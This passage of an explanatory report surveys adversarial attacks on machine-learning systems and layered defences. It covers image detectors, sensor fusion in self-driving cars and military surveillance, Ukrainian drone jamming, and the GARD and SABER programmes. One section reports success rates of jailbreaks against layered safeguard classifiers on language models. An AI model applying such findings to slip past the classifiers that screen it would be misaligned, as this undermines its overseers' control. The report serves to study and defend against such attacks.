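|---|---|---|
| Fewer colour levels | 8.9 dB | 12.9 dB |
| Smoothing | 1.1 dB | −0.4 dB |
| Feature squeezing (both) | 10.8 dB | 9.0 dB |
| Specialists+1 | 5.2 dB | not tested |
| Three detectors | not tested | 4.3 dB |

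On digits, the protection from the two parts of feature squeezing, colour reduction and smoothing, roughly adds up, but smoothing contributes only about 1 dB. On CIFAR-10, the two together were easier to beat than colour reduction alone. This is odd, because a picture that gets past both should normally get past either one. The search for attacks on colour reduction probably missed some smaller perturbations, so all these figures are upper limits on the size of perturbation an attacker needs.

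To find out why the three detectors added so little, He and colleagues built attacks against each one separately and tried them on the other two. Gong's detector is a network trained to recognise adversarial images. Metzen's is similar but works from the classifier's inner layers, and Feinman's measures how typical the values in the last hidden layer are.

| Attack designed for | Also fooled Gong's | Also fooled Metzen's | Also fooled Feinman's |
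|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's | | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's | 51% | | 92% |
| Feinman's | 21% | 18% | |

Adding Feinman's detector to Metzen's would stop only 8 per cent of the attacks designed to evade Metzen's, whereas adding Metzen's to Feinman's would stop 82 per cent of those designed to evade Feinman's. An extra layer can therefore help against an attacker who knows about only one detector, depending on which one it is, but an attacker who knows about all three will design attacks to evade them all.

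Attacks also transfer between classifiers, but estimates of how often vary widely. In the RAND experiment on CIFAR-10, an attacker without access to the model did nearly as much damage as one with full knowledge. The RAND team suggests that the pictures in CIFAR-10 may be so uniform that any two networks trained on them turn out alike. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) cites a study with less convenient assumptions, in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33 per cent of the time. If the difference comes from the data, a designer who wants a second model to fail independently should train it on different data, and preferably on a different kind of sensor.

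### Safeguards around language models

Developers of language models often use one classifier to screen requests and another to screen answers. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that such a pair cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. In a later public challenge, 339 people tried to get past a version of the system, and four completed all eight levels.

Later that year Ian McKenzie and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI built a comparable set of layers from openly available parts. The standard attacks they tried on a set of especially dangerous requests never succeeded. An attack designed for the layered system succeeded 71 per cent of the time, and one prepared without access to it succeeded 33 per cent of the time. As with the single defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, the low success rates of standard attacks were a poor guide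 to how well an adaptive attack would do. The layers made the attacker's work harder, and the public challenge suggests that few people had the skill or patience to finish it. But nobody could have predicted the 71 per cent success rate by multiplying the failure rates of the separate layers.

### A Jeep, a reflector and a recorded voice

Attackers outside a laboratory have less control over what each sensor receives, which should help a layered defence. Zhang and colleagues at RAND imagined an enemy trying to hide a valuable vehicle from three automatic systems, which analysed aerial video, radar images and intercepted speech.

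For the video test, they attached printed adversarial patches to a Jeep, drove it through brush and desert, and filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet. They had full knowledge of the three detection networks and designed one patch to tolerate changes of scale. When they inserted the patches digitally into the networks' own test pictures, detection fell almost to zero. The printed patches worked only up to about 100 feet, where the networks detected the Jeep as two separate objects. Above that height, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

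Zhang and colleagues extrapolate that hiding something from a distant surveillance aircraft might take a patch the size of a football field. The size needed depends on the camera's lens as well as its distance, because both affect how many pixels the patch covers. The networks were also imperfect, and one often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch.

The radar test was a simulation in which the team added corner reflectors to radar images of ten types of military vehicle. A corner reflector is a set of three metal plates at right angles that sends a radar's energy straight back, so one a foot wide can look as large as a 500-square-metre object. Mean average precision, a score for both finding and identifying the vehicles, fell from 57 to 32 per cent when there was a reflector at the centre of each vehicle. Reflectors placed randomly in the scene had no effect. Retraining the network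 on images with centred reflectors brought the score back to 56 per cent.

The researchers conclude that reflectors are a poor tactic, partly because a bright spot attracts attention. But their retrained network had learned to cope with one size of reflector in one position, much as the AIM-9P missile coped with American flares. They expect that large enough reflectors could hide a vehicle completely.

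In the speech test, a network identified speakers of Mandarin correctly 82 per cent of the time on average. Crude changes did more damage than most people would expect:

| Change to the recording | Speaker identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Adversarial noise | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The adversarial noise came from a method for fooling transcription software, so the 70 per cent figure measures how well the attack transfers to a different task. It probably understates what an attack designed for that task could do. When the team sent recordings over a real radio, static made the transcription software fail on both altered and unaltered speech.

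### One detection every 3.3 seconds

Video seems to provide many layers for nothing, because each frame gives the detector another chance. Zhang and colleagues estimate that even a patch that works 99 per cent of the time would leave a moving vehicle exposed once every 3.3 seconds. At 30 frames a second, one failure per 100 frames gives

$$\frac{100}{30} \approx 3.3\ \text{seconds}$$

They think this is enough for clever software to follow the vehicle. They say in a note to their report that the figure is based on the assumption that errors in different frames are uncorrelated.

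Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so the assumption that frames are independent is doubtful. Suppose instead that the patch either works or fails for ten seconds at a time, until the viewing angle has changed enough to matter. The detector still finds the vehicle in 1 per cent of frames, but those frames come in runs that are on average nearly 17 minutes apart. Over a five-minute flight, the vehicle then has a 74 per cent chance of going undetected, compared with practically zero if frames were independent.

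The ten seconds are only an illustration, but the drone flights support the same conclusion. The effect of the patches depended strongly on altitude, which hardly changes between frames. A second aircraft at another height or angle would therefore do more than a faster camera to make the looks independent.

### Combining different sensors

Zhang and colleagues have more confidence in sensor fusion, which combines the results of several kinds of sensor. They point out that a printed patch wouldn't fool a radar or a system that detects radio traffic. This argument is physically sound for the sensors they chose, since ink barely affects a radar echo, but they didn't build or attack a combined system to test it.

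The result also depends on the rule for combining the sensors' reports. Suppose each of three sensors misses a real target 10 per cent of the time and reports a false target 1 per cent of the time, and that their errors are independent.

| Report a target if | Real targets missed | False reports |
|---|---|---|
| Any sensor detects it | 0.1% | 3% |
| At least two do | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| All three do | 27% | 0.0001% |

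Under the "any sensor" rule, an enemy has to fool all three sensors to hide but only one to trigger a false report. Requiring the sensors to agree protects against decoys but makes hiding easier, so a designer has to decide which attack would do more harm.

Sensors can also fail together when no one is attacking them. Zhang and colleagues at RAND describe the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car struck her as she crossed a road at night with her bicycle. The car had lidar, radar and a camera. In the last 5.6 seconds, its software changed its classification of her at least six times, and each time it discarded its record of her previous movements, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. In their reading, two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. They recommend that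 a system keep a running record of every object's observations, whatever its current label.

The RAND report appeared in 2022 and described adversarial attacks as limited to one type of sensor. A year earlier, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, had fooled two types with one object. Paint changes a camera's picture but not a lidar's measurements, so they altered the shape of ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone, which affects both. They assumed full knowledge of the driving software and tested at several levels of realism:

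- **Recorded road scenes.** The altered objects escaped detection more than 91 per cent of the time, across three types of object and the fusion methods of two open-source driving systems. Attacks designed for one fusion method worked on another about 75 per cent of the time.
- **Real lidar.** A 3D-printed object escaped detection in 107 of 108 frames.
- **Camera and lidar at miniature scale.** The object escaped both from 85 to 90 per cent of positions.
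- **Driving simulator.** The car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

The experiment didn't include a road test of a full-sized car with both sensors. Still, it disproves the assumption that an attacker can't reach both sensors at once. Cameras and lidar measure different things, but both respond to shape, and an attacker can exploit whatever the sensors have in common. A camera and a radio interceptor have much less in common, so the RAND team's combination may well be harder to defeat.

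An attacker may not need to interfere with every sensor. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a lidar-spoofing attack from 2022 that compromised all eight systems tested, some of which also used a camera. The attack placed false points where they were consistent with the camera's image, so comparing the two sensors didn't expose it.

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five systems that combine a camera with a radar. The researchers altered one sensor's data at a time, using eight kinds of change to the camera pictures, such as blur, and three to the radar data. Moderate changes to the pictures caused severe errors even though the radar data were intact. Changes to the radar data did much less harm. The researchers attribute the difference to the networks' heavy reliance on the camera, which supplies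 far more detail, and to the filtering that designers already apply to radar data. In these systems the radar improves accuracy in normal conditions but doesn't take over when the camera fails. The changes were generic, so an attack optimised for a particular system could do more damage. An attack on a real camera might do less, because the tests altered recorded data.

There is little evidence that combining sensors works as a defence. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the perception of self-driving cars and found that only a few attacked combined sensors. Sixteen proposed combining sensors as a defence, often without testing whether this would stop the attack they had demonstrated. Most of the studies used simulations or recorded data.

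### Managing the risk without a robust model

If similar models fail together, a designer can instead surround one model with obstacles of a completely different kind. Raff and colleagues argue that most companies should do this and leave robust training for later. They support the argument with a simple cost model. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the robust model does as well on attacks as on normal inputs, and that all errors cost the same. Ignoring the cost of training, the two models then break even when

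$$z = A\,p$$

If the ordinary model is 95 per cent accurate and 1 per cent of inputs are attacks, a robust model is worth having only if it is at least 94.05 per cent accurate, a loss of no more than 0.95 percentage points. Current robust models lose far more than that. The average loss on ImageNet is 8.5 percentage points, so if the ordinary model is 90 per cent accurate, the robust one is worth having only when more than 9 per cent of inputs are attacks.

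The conclusion depends heavily on what an attack costs. If a successful attack does $k$ times as much harm as an ordinary error, their equation gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{z}{k\,(A-z)}$$

With $k = 100$, the break-even point in the same example falls from 9 per cent to about 0.1 per cent of inputs. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for instance when a fraudster moves a loan beyond the reach of the courts.

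Some alternatives to adding a second classifier make attacks rarer or easier to notice. A company can require a credit card before it gives access to the model, add hand-written rules that are hard to get around, or have people check a random sample of the model's answers. If checkers find no attack among 3,000 randomly chosen inputs, the company can be 95 per cent confident that attacks make up less than about 0.1 per cent of all inputs. These measures resemble the layers of a military radio more closely than a second classifier does, because a perturbation that fools the model doesn't help an attacker pass an identity check.

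Raff and colleagues give two examples. In one, researchers built a copy of a commercial spam filter and used it to find messages that the original would let through, but the company's other checks still worked. In the other, fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a tax office's face recognition and obtained 77 million dollars with false invoices. Raff and colleagues think that fingerprints, or a cryptographic key issued in person, would have prevented most of the fraud, and they do not suggest a more robust face recogniser.

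One weakness of the argument is the assumption that the share of attacks is fixed. Attackers choose their targets, so a model known to be easy to fool will attract more attacks, and a low rate last year is a poor guide to next year. The judgement that attackers rarely have full knowledge of a model is also less reliable when a company builds on a publicly released one. Raff and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They expect adversarial attacks to become the easiest remaining way in once a company has closed the easier ones, and they advise companies to plan for long-term robustness.

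They also list cases in which robust models are already worthwhile. The list includes banks, suppliers whose models other companies build into their products, and software that customers can take apart, such as an antivirus program whose detector outsiders reverse-engineered and evaded. It also includes governments, because a hostile state has the resources to try many kinds of attack at once. A military system is therefore an exception to their advice.

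## Secrecy, reserve modes and the speed of replacement

Armed forces expect their defences to fail eventually, so they prepare replacements. Zhang and colleagues at RAND draw on the historian Alfred Price's work on radio and radar in the Second World War to argue that each side had to be quick to notice when the enemy had defeated a technique and to replace it.

Withdrawal matters because a broken technique can harm the side still using it. British bombers carried a radar called Monica to warn of fighters behind them, and German night fighters had a receiver that homed in on it. The British discovered this in July 1944, when a German crew landed at an English airfield by mistake, and Bomber Command then took Monica out of its aircraft.

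### How long each step takes

Zhang and colleagues estimate how long the same cycle would take for a military AI system under attack:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Notice the attack | Highly variable; depends on luck, spot checks or statistical alerts |
| Develop a patch, countermeasure or new tactic | Days to weeks |
| Install a software update | Hours |
| Train personnel | Weeks |

The first step, noticing the attack, is the hardest to plan for. A radio operator usually notices jamming at once because the link fails, but a classifier under attack still gives an answer. In the surveillance system the RAND team imagined, people review only what the software detects, so they never see a vehicle that an attack has hidden from it. To find the attack, someone has to look through pictures in which the software reported nothing. If the attack affects one such picture in a thousand and the staff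 check 100 a day at random, they will take ten days on average to find one. Checking more pictures may therefore save more time than writing patches faster.

### Weekly changes in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows how fast the cycle can run. Both sides use first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from an on-board camera. The commands and video usually travel by radio. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025), both sides have been racing since 2023 to move their drones to new frequencies and to find and jam the frequencies the enemy is using.

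For *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, Molloy interviewed 38 soldiers, manufacturers and other specialists. In 2023 the drones mainly used two bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz. If the two original bands together spanned 40 megahertz, a jammer that spreads the same power over all 900 megahertz puts only 1/22 as much into each megahertz, a loss of 13.5 dB. Both armies therefore need many more jammers, and Molloy reports that coverage along the front still has gaps.

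One interviewee said changes came every week. Long-range drones change more slowly, and a major modification takes four to six weeks.

Many drones now also hop between frequencies. Schwennesen writes in *Eyewitness to war* that an enemy could in theory predict and imitate the hopping, but that Russian units have been much better at broadband noise than at systematic spoofing. Control links have survived the noise, while video remains vulnerable, probably partly because it needs a higher data rate. If commands need 10,000 bits per second and video needs 5 million, the same radio band gives the video 500 times less processing gain, or 27 dB less.

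Even a fast organisation can't change its equipment quickly if the hardware can't be reprogrammed. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes the X2, a fixed-frequency drone that the American company Skydio designed to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces met little jamming. The X2 did badly against Russian jammers in 2022. Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine over the next two years while they developed a successor that resists jamming.

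### Drones without a radio link

Some drones avoid jamming by trailing an optical fibre that carries the commands and the video, because a jammer can't add anything to the signal inside the fibre. The Ukrainian radio specialist Serhiy Beskrestnov first documented Russian drones of this kind on 7 March 2024, and Molloy writes that Ukraine had copied them a week later.

That week understates how long the change took. One manufacturer told Molloy that his company had built a fibre-optic drone in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost 1,000 dollars. At that price, a 20-kilometre spool would have cost 40,000 dollars. Fibre production grew only in 2024 and 2025. By January 2026 both sides' fibre-optic drones typically reached 15 to 25 kilometres, and there have since been reports of 40 to 50 kilometres.

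The Lowy Institute judges that controlling drones through fibre-optic cable has severely limited the effect of electronic warfare on them. But the spool is heavy and the cable catches on trees, so the drones had to fly slowly through the woods of Russia's Kursk region, where Ukrainian soldiers shot them down with shotguns. The Atlantic Council lists other responses, including physical barriers, radar tripwires and acoustic sensors.

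Machine vision also lets a drone fly without the link to its pilot, at least for the last part of the flight. The pilot chooses a target, the software locks on to it in the camera image, and the drone steers itself the rest of the way. CSIS reports that this typically works from about a kilometre away. Russian portable jammers protect a valuable target only within 200 to 300 metres, so the drone can lock on before it reaches the jamming.

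According to CSIS, the share of drones that hit their targets rises from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent with the software, and each target takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. These figures come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, not controlled trials. Resistance to jamming explains only part of the improvement, because the software also helps less skilled pilots. Highly skilled pilots already succeeded 30 to 50 per cent of the time without it.

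Neither method protects the camera, which still records whatever the enemy puts in front of it. Both armies use inflatable tanks and camouflage, and Ukrainian engineers keep retraining their target-recognition software on new battlefield data. On-board vision has made the drones harder to jam, but they now depend more on a classifier that decoys can fool.

### Modes kept for war

An enemy can prepare only for what he knows about. Armed forces therefore give some radars, radios and jammers war reserve modes, which are frequencies, waveforms or procedures that they don't use in peacetime. An enemy who records a radar's transmissions for years learns only its ordinary modes. When war begins, the operators switch to the reserve modes, and the enemy has to start his analysis again under fire. Window worked in a similar way over Hamburg, because the British had held it back.

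A reserve mode gives a temporary advantage, because the enemy can start recording it the first time it is used. Keeping it secret also makes it harder to test, since crews can't practise with it where an enemy might listen. A fault that tests against realistic jamming would have exposed may not appear until the mode is used in war.

### Models on a shelf

Zhang and colleagues tested an equivalent for classifiers, which they call shelved models. The defender splits the training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each, and puts one into service. If he has good reason to think that an enemy has stolen its parameters, he replaces it with one of the others, so that any stolen parameters belong to a model no longer in use.

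They tried this on the small CIFAR-10 classifier from their experiment on attackers' knowledge. That classifier's accuracy was 8 per cent under a white-box attack and 18 per cent under a black-box one. Models trained on a third of the data each scored 10 to 12 per cent under the same black-box attack, hardly better than guessing.

A short calculation shows when the shelf is worth having. Let $p$ be the probability that an enemy has stolen the model in service. The accuracy under attack of a single model trained on all the data is then, on average,

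$$8p + 18(1-p) = 18 - 10p$$

per cent. This falls below 12 when $p$ is more than 0.6, and below 10 when $p$ is more than 0.8. The shelf therefore helps only if theft is more likely than not, and then by at most four percentage points. Even this assumes that the defender notices every theft in time. Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend shelving only when a fully informed attack is very likely.

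Training every model on the full data set would avoid the loss of accuracy, but an attacker could then use a stolen model to design attacks on its replacement. In the RAND experiment, attacks designed on such a stand-in worked almost as well as those designed on the model itself. A radio can escape jamming by moving to a reserve frequency, but a new model for the same task shares much of the old one's weakness. A reserve that used a different kind of sensor would be closer to a military reserve mode.

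### What to hide and what to publish

Keeping the model secret preserved little of its accuracy in the RAND experiment, and Zhang and colleagues consider even 18 per cent accuracy low enough to disrupt operations. They still advise the military to protect its training data and design details, because an attacker without them has to collect and label his own data.

Protecting them depends largely on ordinary computer security. The National Academies' report on testing military AI, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. An intruder who can steal a model may have better options than adversarial examples. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) notes that attacking the AI system directly is often more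 practical for someone with access to the computers.

An enemy can also capture a weapon. According to CSIS, Ukrainian companies encrypt the software on their drones because an enemy can copy captured hardware within weeks. Encryption makes the model harder to read, but an enemy with a working drone might still show it decoys and see which ones it accepts. The same companies often build on open-source vision software, which an enemy can also use as a starting point.

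Kerckhoffs's principle is to rely only on the key being secret. One reason to follow it is that an operator can change a stolen key in moments, but not a whole design. Another is that outsiders can look for flaws in a published design. Bruce Draper, who managed a US military research programme on adversarial attacks, made this second argument in an announcement by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, 2021). He pointed out that cryptographers had embraced openness and found that "the technology will improve". Outsiders have broken many published defences that their designers had tested and believed in, which supports his argument.

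The case for secrecy is that publication helps attackers immediately, while a repair may take months or never come. In cryptography, the designer can usually publish the method and still rely on the key. A classifier has no equally good key, so publishing all of it tells attackers everything they could want to know. A reasonable compromise is to publish the defence method and test results but keep the trained parameters and data private. The public can then test the method, and the remaining secrecy adds a little protection without being the only defence.

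A developer who releases a model's weights for anyone to download gives up secrecy. Attackers can practise on an exact copy without sending queries that a monitor might notice. The developer also can't withdraw the model, because people keep their copies, and a later patch protects only those who install it. The model's defences therefore have to work against an attacker who knows everything about it, unless the company using it adds private safeguards.

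### GARD and SABER

Draper's programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), was meant to produce defences against broad categories of attack. When DARPA (2019) announced it, existing defences protected against specific attacks chosen in advance. GARD also built tools for testing defences. Armory lets researchers run the same attacks repeatedly on different defences, and APRICOT is a collection of pictures for research on physical adversarial patches. Google contributed a set of deliberately flawed defences that researchers can use to practise finding faults.

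GARD was due to finish in the 2024 fiscal year, and the Pentagon requested no money for it for 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). DARPA passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's AI office. Matt Turek of DARPA said that GARD had built state-of-the-art defences against both noise patterns and physical attacks. Even so, the most robust models on RobustBench still make many mistakes under attack. The testing tools may be the programme's more lasting result.

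A newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), tests whole vehicles. DARPA's *SABER* page says that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the risks to battlefield AI systems "remain largely unknown". SABER is assembling a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack self-driving ground vehicles and then drones. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a plan for nine months of exercises on each type of vehicle. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told the magazine that earlier work had focused too much on the model and neglected sensors, data links and the surroundings.

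The exercises should also improve on RAND's small experiment. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the team will receive different amounts of information about the systems, to measure how much each level of access helps. The team will also have to consider several sensors at once, such as cameras and lidar on the ground vehicles.

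DARPA announced SABER in March 2025 as a 24-month programme. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract in February 2026 (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). In May, Kitware (2026), a software company developing physical attacks for the programme, announced a two-year, $4 million contract. No results seem to be public yet.

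### Patching one attack or a whole class

A patch for an ordinary program usually corrects a mistake in the code and so stops every input that exploited it, but a trained model typically has no single faulty line to correct. Georgetown University's CSET (2023) describes a 2022 workshop where experts discussed how far standard security processes such as patching can handle weaknesses in AI. Zhang and colleagues write that updating a model after an attack is often trivial, but they claim only that this protects it against "that specific example". Their retraining against radar reflectors covered one size of reflector in one position. In its 2021 announcement, DARPA similarly warns that defences often fail when an attack changes even slightly.

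Adversarial training does better because it partly protects against a whole class of attacks, those within the perturbation budget. In radio, a new spreading code defeats every jammer that relied on the old one, including jammers the defender has never encountered.

Faster patching adds little protection if the attacker can quickly get around each patch and the defender is slow to notice. Suppose an attacker needs one day after each patch to compute and print a new sticker, while the defender needs ten days to notice it and another seven to patch the model. The defender is then protected for one day in 18, or about 6 per cent of the time. Patching in one day instead of seven raises that only to 8 per cent. If the patch instead blocked enough similar attacks that the attacker needed 30 days to find a new one, the defender would be protected for 30 days in 47, or 64 per cent of the time, even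 if patching still took seven days.
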